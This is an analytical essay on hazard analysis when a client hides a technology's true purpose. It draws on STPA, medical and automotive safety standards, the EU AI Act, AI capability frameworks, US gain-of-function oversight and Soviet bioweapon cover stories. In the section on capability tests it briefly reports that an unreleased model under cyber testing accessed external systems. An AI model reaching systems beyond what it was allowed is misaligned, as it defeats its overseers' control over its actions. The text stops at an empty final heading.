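The people asked must also know enough to answer the question. Urbina and his colleagues needed only five minutes because they knew what their model's scores meant. If they had hired a contractor to improve the software and described the job only as raising one score while lowering another, the contractor could have heard the same question at the same conference and been unable to answer it.

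## Can hazards be analysed when the use is unknown?

Engineers can find some hazards in a technology without knowing its use. But they often can't tell how serious those hazards are, and they are likely to miss any that come from the setting, such as who acts on the output. In safety engineering, the people who build a part for an unknown use write down how they expect others to use it, and whoever installs the part checks whether they were right. This works if nobody has chosen a use yet and can work if the use is confidential, but it fails if the builders believe a cover story.

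### Where the use enters the analysis

John Thomas's definitions of a loss and a hazard belong to a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Older methods divide a system into components, estimate how often each will fail, and combine the estimates. Nancy Leveson, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Thomas in 2018, objects that accidents also happen when no component has failed. In one of her examples, a car-hire company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the disabled cars.

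The device had worked correctly. Its designers had presumably assumed that only a thief would move a car with its engine off, and they could have tested the device on its own for years without thinking of a ferry.

Analysts need to know something about a system's use from the first of STPA's four steps, when they choose the losses they want to prevent and list the hazards that could lead to them. They then reverse each hazard to get a constraint, so "aircraft come too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart". Management, regulators or customers may decide which losses count. Thomas's sample hazards include a drone that "does not complete surveillance mission", because the people who sent it would not get what they wanted. Someone the drone was watching might consider the completed mission a loss. Analysts can apply STPA to either view, but they can't use it to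 find out whose view they have left out. If a client hides who a system will affect, analysts also don't learn what those people could lose.

Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who or what gives commands, who or what carries them out, and what information comes back. In the invented pedestrian counter, the matching software controls whether the counting software adds one to the total, and a planner at the transport department reads the total. If a police unit uses the same software to look for particular people, the matching software alerts an operator, who sends an officer to stop somebody in the street. Thomas points out that drawing the diagram can expose missing feedback. In the diagram of the police use, the analysts might notice that nobody tells the operator when an officer stops the wrong person. They couldn't notice this in the pedestrian counter's diagram, which has no officer.

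In the third step, they ask when each command would be unsafe. A controller can fail to give a necessary command, give one it shouldn't, give one at the wrong time, or continue one for too long or too short a time. Thomas's example is an aircraft's automatic brakes, which should come on after landing but not during a normal take-off. If engineers know only that the system can apply the brakes, he writes, its safety is "impossible to assess without considering the context". In the last step, they work out why an unsafe command might occur. A sensor could be faulty, for example, or the software could wrongly register that the aircraft had landed.

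By context, Thomas means circumstances such as take-off, not the customer's motives. Engineers who know their brakes will go on an airliner can think about take-off and landing without knowing which airline will buy it. STPA therefore requires people to know only enough about the real purpose to picture the setting, and an honest but incomplete description may be sufficient.

Analysts can also start before the design is finished. Thomas says they need only one controller, one command and one thing to control, and can fill in the diagram later. He also says the analysis is easier "if relevant information is not intentionally missing". He was advising analysts to include what they already know, but the advice applies equally to clients who withhold information from analysts.

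### Intended use in medicine

The international standard ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Under this definition, which is looser than Thomas's, a scalpel's blade is a hazard even though surgeons want it to be sharp. A manufacturer can find many hazards of this kind, such as electricity or moving parts, by examining the device.

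The manufacturer must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, which requires knowing the use. The official guidance, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), therefore begins the analysis with the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer describes the illness, the patients, the part of the body, the user, the place of use and how the device works.

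An example in the guidance shows how much a device's risk can depend on how people use it. A wire inside the device carries 220 volts. The chance that its insulation cracks is 1 in 100, and the chance that the cracked insulation falls off is 1 in 10. The chance that a user then turns the device on is 1 in 10, and so is the chance that the user removes the cover. Multiplying these figures gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that the live wire is within the user's reach. The last two figures depend on what users do, so if the manufacturer sold the same device to a workshop whose staff always removed the cover, the risk would be ten times as high.

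Manufacturers must also consider misuse that results from predictable human behaviour, even if it is deliberate, but not misuse that they couldn't reasonably foresee. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives the example of a surgeon who uses a disposable scalpel for experimental surgery on the nervous system. It warns manufacturers to distinguish between failing to anticipate something and dismissing it as unforeseeable. A cover story makes this harder. A team that thinks it is working for a transport department might consider a search for named people too unlikely to plan for, while a team that knew about the police unit would expect it.

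The guidance assumes that manufacturers get better at anticipating misuse as they learn how people use their products. ISO 14971 requires them to actively collect this information, but an AI company can't do this itself when a customer runs its model on a classified network.

The guidance on laboratory tests is the closest parallel to the pedestrian software. Most tests have two users, the person who measures something in a sample and the doctor who acts on the result. A measurement counts as incorrect if its error exceeds the limit for its medical use. The same error can therefore matter for one decision and not for another, so knowing a device's error rate isn't enough to tell whether it is safe. For example, the guidance lists using a home-testing device in critical care as a foreseeable misuse, because the device might not be accurate enough.

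Even a fully informed manufacturer might not identify surveillance as a danger using ISO's definition of harm, which is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Following a healthy person around a city might cause none of these. Thomas's broader idea of a loss could cover such surveillance.

### One error, two uses

The pedestrian counter shows why the use matters so much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200,000 people walk past the cameras in a day and the software wrongly merges 1 in 10,000 of them with somebody else. The count would be 20 too low, an error of 0.01%, and the transport department would have no reason to worry.

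Now suppose the police unit uses the same software to look for ten people whose appearance it stored that morning. All ten walk past, and the software detects 90% of them, which gives nine true alerts. It also wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 of the other passers-by with somebody on the list, which gives 20 false alerts. So 20 of the 29 alerts (about 69%) are wrong, and each could lead an officer to stop the wrong person.

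If N people walk past, f is the rate of wrong matches, L is the number of listed people among them and d is the share of those people the software detects, then:

share of alerts that are wrong = fN / (fN + dL)

The error in the count is fN/N, or f, so an engineer building a counter can calculate it without knowing L, the number of people on the watch list. For the alarm, the share of alerts that are wrong depends heavily on L. With one listed person instead of ten, about 96% of alerts would be wrong. With 1,000, only about 2% would be. To get the share down to 10% with ten listed people, the team would have to reduce wrong matches to 1 in 200,000, one-twentieth of the rate the counter needed.

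The example uses the same error rate in both cases, a simplification that makes the effect of the use easier to see. A real counter compares each passer-by with thousands of stored descriptions and has many chances to confuse people, while the alarm compares them with only ten. The police could also loosen the matching to find more of the people on their list.

Making the matching looser or stricter can also improve one use at the expense of the other. Suppose 20,000 of the pedestrians disappear behind the bus shelter and come out again. With strict matching, the software recognises 90% of them and counts the other 2,000 twice. With looser matching, it recognises 95% but wrongly merges ten times as many people as it does with strict matching.

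| | Strict matching | Looser matching |
|---|---|---|
| People counted twice | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| People wrongly merged | 20 | 200 |
| Error in the count | 1,980 too high | 800 too high |
| False alerts if used as an alarm | 20 | 200 |
| Share of alerts that are wrong | 69% | about 95% |

A conscientious team would choose the looser matching, because it makes the count more accurate. If the police unit were the real client, the team would have made the alarm much worse by doing its stated job well. Software that made fewer errors of both kinds would improve both uses, but engineers often have to accept more errors of one kind to reduce the other, and they need to know the use to decide which kind to accept.

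*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) puts the two uses in different classes. In the first, a model's predictions inform decisions that can profoundly affect people's lives, and safety is paramount. In the second, people use predictions on a large scale, but little depends on any single one. The pedestrian software could belong to either class without any change to its code.

An engineer could do this calculation without knowing about the police, just by asking what would happen if somebody used the software to look for a few people. The engineer would still have to guess the length of the list and what officers do after an alert. The calculation also covers only the false alerts. If the ten people were on the list for organising a protest, the nine true alerts might do more harm than the 20 false ones.

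### Building a part for an unknown car

A company that makes chips or software for cars may sell the same part to several carmakers, so it often can't know which vehicle the part will go into. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, lets the company develop the part anyway, as a "safety element out of context". The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical and electronic manufacturers' association, explains how carmakers can use such parts safely.

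One of the guideline's examples shows why the supplier has to assume something about the car. Software engages a steering lock only if the car's speed is zero. If the speed signal wrongly reads zero while the car is moving, the steering could lock. If it wrongly shows movement while the car is parked, the lock stays off, which ZVEI classes as safe. But another carmaker might use the same signal to unlock the doors when the car stops, and then the second error could trap the passengers. A supplier who didn't know what the signal was for couldn't tell which error to guard against.

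The supplier therefore writes a safety manual that lists the safety requirements it has assumed and its assumptions of use, which are the conditions it expects the customer to meet. The integrator, the company that builds the part into a larger system, must check that the requirements match those of the actual vehicle and that the assumptions are true. If not, the part is unsuitable or the integrator has to add other protection. The supplier's safety claim holds only if all the relevant assumptions do. ZVEI warns that integrators can easily overlook the work involved, such as running the tests specified in the manual.

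In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues express these conditions as contracts. A contract ⟨A, G⟩ means that the component guarantees behaviour G if the assumptions A about its surroundings are true. Some contracts have to hold wherever the component is used, while others apply only in some settings, for instance because an algorithm's accuracy depends on the machine around it. The researchers demonstrated this with software that moves the lifting arms of two construction machines into a set position.

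They developed the method partly because ISO 26262 specifies what information an integrator needs but gives no systematic way to record and check the assumptions. They also stress that safety is a property of the whole system, so a supplier can't promise that a part is safe in every vehicle, only that it will behave in a certain way under certain conditions.

The team building the pedestrian counter could do something similar. They might state in the manual that the software deletes each description after an hour, that nobody attaches names to the descriptions, and that only the totals leave the system. They might add that 1 wrong merge in 10,000 is acceptable because wrong merges only make the total slightly inaccurate.

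A client with a confidential use could check this list without disclosing the use to the team. If the last assumption was false, the client could ask for a lower error rate or build its own safeguards. Asking for a lower rate would reveal something about the use, but much less than a full explanation would. Written assumptions can therefore help with compartmentalised work and abstracted problems, as long as someone who knows the use checks them and wants the system to be safe.

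ISO 26262 also deals with functions that the customer doesn't need. A part made for many customers often has more functions than any one of them wants. According to ZVEI, the integrator should keep the extra functions inactive, for instance by monitoring what the software does. Removing the code is another option. In the pedestrian software, the function that looks up a passer-by's earlier movements would be an obvious candidate for removal, since counting people doesn't require it.

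### When the client supplies false assumptions

If the police unit is posing as a transport department, the team's assumptions will be reasonable but wrong. The team has heard only about pedestrian totals, so it writes that nobody will attach names to the descriptions. The unit reads this and knows it is false, because it plans to attach names. Under the car industry's procedure, the unit should then reject the software or add protection. But it ordered the software so that it could follow named people, and reporting the mismatch would reveal its deception.

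Nobody has technically broken Šljivo and colleagues' contract, because the team promised certain behaviour only if its assumptions were true, and those assumptions were false. The team's paperwork could be perfect even though the people on the pavement had no protection.

Carmakers usually have a strong reason to find a mismatch, because a steering lock that engages on the road could injure their customers and damage their business. The police unit has the opposite incentive. The procedure depends on the integrator wanting the same safe result as the supplier, and a client with a cover story may not want that. The physicist who spotted the planners' false assumption at Oak Ridge, by contrast, had every reason to point it out.

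Written assumptions have some use even against a dishonest client. An employee of the unit or a later auditor could compare the manual with what the system does. The team can also build some assumptions into the software, by making it delete descriptions automatically or by leaving out any way to search them. A client with the source code can reverse these choices, but it would need an engineer to do so, who might learn the real purpose.

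The client's requests may also not match its stated purpose. A counter doesn't need to keep descriptions for a month, and a transport department has little reason to pay to reduce wrong merges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000. Clients also ask for unnecessary accuracy and storage for innocent reasons, so such a request doesn't prove anything. But a team that had written down why one hour and 1 in 10,000 were enough would be more likely to notice the request and ask about it.

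### Purpose in the EU AI Act

Many of the AI Act's duties also depend on a system's intended purpose, as the provider's own documents describe it. Leaseurope, a trade association, points out that the Act treats AI for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. A bank might use similar software and the same customer records for both tasks.

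The pedestrian software's legal position could change with its purpose. If it only counted pedestrians, it would probably not be high-risk. If police used it to identify people remotely by their physical features, it would be high-risk, and the Act bans police from using such systems live in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people. If an intelligence service used it only for national security, the Act wouldn't apply. Lawyers might also disagree about whether software that mainly recognises clothes identifies people by their physical features.

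The last of these results comes from Article 2, which excludes AI systems that public or private organisations supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If somebody later uses such a system for ordinary policing or civilian work, the Act applies to that use. A contractor who believes a cover story could therefore spend months complying with the wrong law, and a secret military client might never have to do the risk analysis that its contractor assumes the Act requires.

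The contractor might not be responsible for that analysis. The Act's main duties fall on the provider, which can be an organisation that has a system developed for it and puts the system into service under its own name. If the police unit did this, the duty would fall on the organisation that knew the real purpose. That is a sensible way to assign legal responsibility, but it doesn't help the engineers foresee hazards. If their firm sold the software under its own name instead, the firm would be the provider and would have to rely on what the client told it.

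The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which don't require the developer to choose one purpose. Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing the models, reducing those risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models from theft. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The documentation must still describe the tasks the developer intends the model to perform and the kinds of system it can go into, which in practice is a written assumption about use. The military exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military or security purposes, so the developer of a model that is also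 sold to the public keeps these duties when an army starts using it.

The EU postponed much of the Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force and that most rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027. They require providers to analyse the risks of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, much as ISO 14971 does. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the rules will apply to AI safety components in products such as medical devices from August 2028, and high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030. The original bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. Developers of general-purpose models therefore already have to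 assess systemic risks, but providers of high-risk surveillance systems don't yet have to analyse the risks of their systems' intended purpose and foreseeable misuse.

A ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. As Cooley explains, a provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably and repeatedly does so without significant modification and lacks adequate safeguards. The ban therefore covers capability as well as purpose, and documenting a respectable purpose doesn't exempt a company. An organisation that uses the system but doesn't provide it breaks the rule only if it uses it to make such material.

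A test based on capability works well here because anyone can see that some of the output is unlawful. The test is harder to apply to images of adults, since a picture doesn't show whether the person consented. It would be harder still to write such a rule for software that finds people in crowds, because police could use the same function to find a lost child or to follow a journalist.

### Judging a model by what it can do

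AI companies use a similar test for the most dangerous abilities of general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". These safeguards would therefore be the same whether the model had a secret client, a publicly known client or no client.

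Models can also cause trouble before they have any users. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's ability to attack computers, the model accessed external systems. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, and said it was preparing another version of the framework. Studying customers' purposes would not have prevented the incident, because the risk came from OpenAI's own test environment.

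In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company assesses and reduces the risks covered by Californian and EU law. It applies to models that OpenAI has released to others and to some internal models that might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

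Anthropic's policy began with capability levels too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version defined the safeguards each level would require, and Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has main sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review. Its notes on the original safety levels are in an appendix, which suggests fixed thresholds have become less central.

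Capability-based frameworks still need someone to imagine a use. To test whether a model is dangerously good at hacking, testers have to choose what it should attack and which tools it may use. They assume the worst purpose they can think of instead of relying on the customer's account, much as Thomas's analysts assume the worst environment. This makes the frameworks fairly resistant to cover stories, but the tests will miss any harmful purpose that nobody thought to test.

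AI companies' risk frameworks also concentrate on very large harms. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's governance framework covers catastrophic risks and the risks that EU law calls systemic. The pedestrian software would not worry either company's testers, because software that recognises a coat is not very powerful, and following ten people is not a catastrophe in this sense, however bad it may be for those ten. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the ability is already common.

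Capability tests are best at catching hazards where the ability is rare and would be very harmful if misused, such as designing a biological weapon. Nobody can misuse a model that way if it lacks the ability, and a developer who finds that a model has it has a good reason to add safeguards, even without knowing of a particular customer. The drug designers' toxicity model was a milder example of this kind of hazard.

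General tests are much less useful when an ordinary ability becomes dangerous because of where people use it. A model that summarises documents might leave out an address. In an online shop, this could delay a parcel. In an office that selects military targets, the missing address might have been the one that identified a building as a school. A general test could measure how often the model leaves things out, but not how much harm each omission would cause or whether somebody checks the summaries against the originals.

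The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that the relative safety of general-purpose systems depends on the context in which they are used, and that developers have difficulty testing them for every possible use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends borrowing methods from safety engineering to examine both a system's parts and its surroundings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that new tools or instructions can change what a model can do after release. It concludes that evaluation must examine the system as it is actually deployed, because testing one configuration may leave important questions about another unanswered.

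The information needed for such an evaluation may be split between the developer, which knows the model's weaknesses, and the customer, which knows who will act on its output. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that developers of the most advanced models could increase safety by analysing hazards more systematically, and proposes STPA as a possible way to do this. For a confidential deployment, the customer would probably have to draw STPA's diagram of commands and feedback itself, using error rates and known weaknesses supplied by the developer. The developer would also have to measure the right errors, which is difficult if it doesn't know whether the customer is counting people or looking for ten of them.

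## How does oversight of life-science research look for misuse?

In the United States, officials look for dangerous biology by asking what an experiment could produce, whatever its purpose. A scientist whose work could make a virus spread more easily has to report it, even if the aim is a vaccine. This avoids some of the trouble that cover stories cause in hazard analysis, because a false purpose doesn't change what the experiment could produce. But it works only if the scientist sees enough of the project to answer correctly and somebody honest reads the report, and neither was true in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.

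### From mousepox to bird flu

In 2001, researchers in Australia reported that they had accidentally made the mousepox virus much deadlier. They had added the gene for a mouse immune protein to the virus, hoping to control pests by making mice infertile. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and some that the researchers had vaccinated. Their purpose was harmless and they hid nothing. The worry was that somebody might do the same to smallpox, a related virus.

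The US National Academies' 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism drew on this case. Its committee, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that it said should be reviewed before they begin, such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a germ infect new species. Universities already had committees that checked the safety of genetic engineering, and Fink's committee wanted those committees to do the first review. It also proposed a national board of advisers, which the government then created.

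The board reviewed its hardest case after the experiments were over. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but more than half of those known to have caught it had died. Both groups wanted to find out whether it could evolve to cause a pandemic. In December 2011 the board advised the journals Science and Nature to publish the results without the details that would let others repeat the work. Critics argued that scientists who monitor bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. In March 2012, after reading revised papers, the board reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full.

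The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, had helped pay for both projects. Yet the board saw neither project until the groups had made the viruses and written their papers. By then, it could only advise on publication. If reviewers had seen the plans earlier, they could have asked for a safer experiment.

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The government therefore began checking earlier. Under its 2012 policy, federal agencies searched the research they funded for projects that used any of 15 dangerous agents, including anthrax, Ebola virus and H5N1, and could have any of seven effects:

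- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, or easier to transmit or disperse
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

If the results could also be directly misapplied to do serious harm, the project was dual use research of concern, or DURC. A second policy, in 2014, made universities responsible for the first check. The lead researcher reported any work with a listed agent, and a university committee decided whether it was DURC. If it was, the university and the funding agency agreed on a plan to reduce the risk, for example by tightening security or changing how the researchers shared their results.

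A list of agents made the rules easy to follow, because researchers knew whether they worked with anthrax or another agent on it. But mousepox wasn't on the list, so the mousepox experiment that had helped prompt the rules would not have needed a review.

| Rules | Research they covered | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 agents, seven effects | Funding agencies |
| 2014 | The same | University committees, then funding agencies |
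| 2017 | Enhanced germs that could cause a pandemic | A federal department, before funding |
| 2024 | A longer list of agents, plus germs with enhanced pandemic potential | Universities and funding agencies, with a federal department for the riskiest work |
| 2026 | Any biological agent, seven effects | University committees, then a single federal body |

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came in July 2026. It keeps the seven effects almost word for word but drops the list of agents. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb,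 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of germs to the possible consequences of the research. The new policy would cover work on mousepox if it could have serious consequences for society.

### What a lead researcher has to do

Suppose a university virologist wants to know which mutations would help a bird flu virus infect pigs. Before applying for federal money, the virologist has to decide whether the work could have any of the seven effects, and confirm the answer in writing. An effect counts if experts in the field would see more than a trivial chance of it, so the virologist can ignore one that is technically possible but highly unlikely. This study probably could have one of the effects, because it might change which species the virus infects, and an outbreak could badly damage farming or public health.

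The virologist and a university committee of at least five experts, none with a conflict of interest, then make a first comparison of the risks and benefits. If a federal agency is considering funding the project, they write a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiment. The plan has to keep the experiment from producing a more dangerous virus, so better locks and air filters aren't enough. A single federal review body reads the assessment and the plan and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practical. The agency can fund the work only if the review body finds that it isn't dangerous gain-of-function research.

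If the project goes ahead, the university committee checks it at least once a year. If the virus unexpectedly becomes more dangerous, the virologist must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. If a researcher fails to recognise such a result, or recognises it but doesn't report it, the researcher and the university can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years.

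Other people check the virologist's answer. A university official certifies every application, and the agency looks for risky projects that researchers have wrongly marked as safe. The federal review body can also audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the new federal reviews "independent, top-down assessments".

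At the end of 2026, officials and universities are still setting this system up. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start, but universities have until mid-January 2027 to create their committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the reviews are in place. NIH's current safety guidelines cover genetic engineering, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biohazards.

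### How the purpose comes back in

The 2026 definition covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven effects. Only "seeks" concerns intention, so the virologist has to report the pig experiment whether its aim is a vaccine or a weapon, even if the sponsor has lied about that aim. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, many duties depend on a system's purpose as stated in the provider's documents.

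Once the review begins, however, the purpose matters again, because reviewers have to weigh the possible harm against benefits such as new medicines or vaccines. A sponsor with a cover story could get a project approved by promising a vaccine, much as robotics researchers can promise to rescue lost hikers. The reviewers would know that the virus might become more dangerous, but they would be comparing that risk with a benefit the sponsor didn't intend to deliver.

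They also couldn't easily tell from the experiment that the promise was false. To test a vaccine against a biological weapon, a laboratory may need to grow some of the agent. In 1970 Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control researcher, studied whether anyone could distinguish offensive from defensive work from the research itself. In *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, he recalls concluding that it was perhaps possible, but that people largely relied on what they already knew or suspected about the country's whole programme. He admits that this was circular. When the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, it still allowed research into their "offensive aspects" where defence required it.

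### How well researchers report their own work

It is hard to say how often researchers miss a project they should have reported, because there is usually no evidence that a "no" was wrong. Individual cases show how researchers can give the wrong answer even when nobody is lying.

In 2022, researchers at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant of the covid-19 virus onto an early strain and infected mice with the hybrid. A federal institute that had funded related work by the group said the researchers should have told it about the experiment. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself, and that its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved it. It also pointed out that the hybrid killed fewer mice than the early strain. But the hybrid killed most of the mice, while ordinary Omicron caused only mild illness. Whether the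 researchers had made a virus more dangerous depended on which of the two original viruses they compared the hybrid with, and a researcher who answers that question alone can choose the more convenient comparison.

The 2026 rules address the argument about funding. A university that receives any federal life-science funding must now evaluate all of its life-science research, including work that others pay for, and report the risky projects every year. The rules don't specify which virus to compare a hybrid with.

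Reviewers can also flag too much. In 2025, officials suspended 40 projects because they might be dangerous gain-of-function research, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on new US rules for high-risk pathogen research. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some concerned antibodies with no direct link to a germ. In the article, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, worries that the new ones could be too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks they will discourage all research on infectious disease. ASM, a society of microbiologists, told CIDRAP that investing in safe laboratories would be better than risking a ban on useful work.

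Lead researchers know the most about their experiments, but they have a strong reason to answer "no", because a "yes" brings months of extra work and perhaps a refusal. The random audits may help by deterring careless answers and showing how common they are. But an auditor who reads only the application will probably miss whatever the researcher left out.

Even a careful, honest researcher can assess only the work they know about. The rules put the duty on the lead researcher, who is responsible for training and supervising everyone in the project and must name its main collaborators. If a sponsor divided the pig experiment among three laboratories without telling any of them about the others, each lead researcher might correctly answer "no" for their own part.

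### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union divided its work in roughly this way. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, around the time its leaders started a large new programme to make weapons with genetic engineering. The treaty forbids countries to make or keep germs and toxins unless they can justify the kind and the amount by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A British draft would also have banned research aimed at producing weapons, but American and Soviet negotiators removed that ban. So a government that lied convincingly about its purpose could do a lot of weapons research while appearing to obey the treaty.

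Much of the new programme ran through Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation for making medicines. Its institutes took orders from the army's Fifteenth Directorate. The work on weapons against people was code-named Ferment. Problem 5, a real programme to defend the country against biological attack, ran alongside it.

Most of the scientists, engineers and technicians who worked on Soviet biological weapons did not know the ultimate purpose of their work, according to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006). Zilinskas attributes this to "legends", the Soviet term for cover stories, which gave every secret activity a peaceful or defensive explanation. For example, work on a dangerous virus would be described as vaccine development.

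Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the programme with Zilinskas, describes its layers of cover stories in slides published by CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland. The "open legend" was that an institute did civilian work. About 15% of the work was civilian, which gave the institute something to tell local people. The "closed legend" was that the institute was researching defences against biological weapons. Only people with a special "F clearance" officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, the main institute for viruses, 30 of 4,200 staff had this clearance.

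The second story was particularly useful because it explained the secrecy. A laboratory preparing defenses against germ warfare has a more obvious need to keep officials out than a medicine factory does. Zilinskas writes that regional officials who asked about the local institute were told its research was defensive and therefore secret. Someone who had seen through the open legend could then believe they had learned the truth.

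The defensive scientists helped the weapons programme without knowing it existed. Those in the anti-plague system, a network of public-health institutes, had orders to tell Biopreparat and the military about any especially virulent strains they found in the field. From 1983 to 1990, the anti-plague institute in Volgograd also worked with two Biopreparat institutes on the bacteria that cause glanders and melioidosis, serious animal diseases that people can catch. The Volgograd institute supplied the bacteria and efficient ways to grow them, one Biopreparat institute studied the immune response, and the other developed strains for weapons.

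Knowledge was also limited near the top. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions. None of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had access to the plans for using the weapons, though they had picked up ideas from military colleagues. Leitenberg's slides name four people who supposedly knew everything, including the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. But the 1990 memorandum describing the programme to him contained some false information.

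Scientists at the military institutes knew about the treaty, but officials told them that the Americans were breaking it too. Biopreparat's scientists say nobody told them about it. When the newspaper Pravda announced that the treaty had come into force, it left out the two articles that set out what the treaty banned and what countries had to destroy.

It is unclear how many people believed the legends. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, remarked that only somebody with milk still wet on their lips could have failed to understand what the work was for. The weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed knew the work was offensive, because all of them had attended briefings at which the KGB, the security service, said that the United States was developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same. But there were only about a dozen of these scientists,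 according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the 2012 book. The archives remain closed, Russian law forbids former staff to discuss the programme, and people who once made weapons have good reason to say they didn't know. The clearance figures are therefore poor evidence of what people guessed, though they are fairly good evidence of what officials told them.

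People who knew the full purpose of their work did not necessarily object to it. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief in 1988, carried one identity document for his army rank and another for his civilian cover. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he describes planning with three colonels to load anthrax onto SS-18 missiles. He doesn't remember giving "a moment's thought" to the fact that they were planning to kill millions. Leitenberg disputes parts of Alibek's account of the missile project and says nobody ever completed it. Alibek's admission of indifference is easier to believe because it reflects badly on him.

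### Why the questions would not have helped

One of Ferment's projects aimed to make anthrax and plague bacteria resistant to several antibiotics. If the institutes had used the American questions, a scientist on this project would have had to answer "yes", even if that scientist believed the closed legend. Asking about effects can therefore identify risky work even when a cover story hides its purpose.

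The Volgograd scientists could probably have answered "no" to all seven questions, because collecting natural bacteria and learning to grow them doesn't make the bacteria more dangerous. To spot the misuse, someone would have had to look at all three institutes together, and only the people running the weapons programme could do that.

Those people would also have received every "yes" answer. A report would have gone to the institute's managers, to the KGB departments that controlled its records and communications, and eventually to the officials who had ordered the work. Those officials already knew that the bacteria were becoming more dangerous, because they had asked for that. Reporting helps only if someone who receives the report is willing and able to stop the project, and a state that is lying about the project can make sure that no such person receives it.

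Outsiders learned about the programme largely from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989 and told British and American officials what he knew. They complained to Moscow in 1990, and Alibek took the draft reply to the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov. Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true," but couldn't end the programme. Gorbachev's government let the first foreign inspectors in in 1991, and Alibek defected in 1992.

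### Could the same system work for AI?

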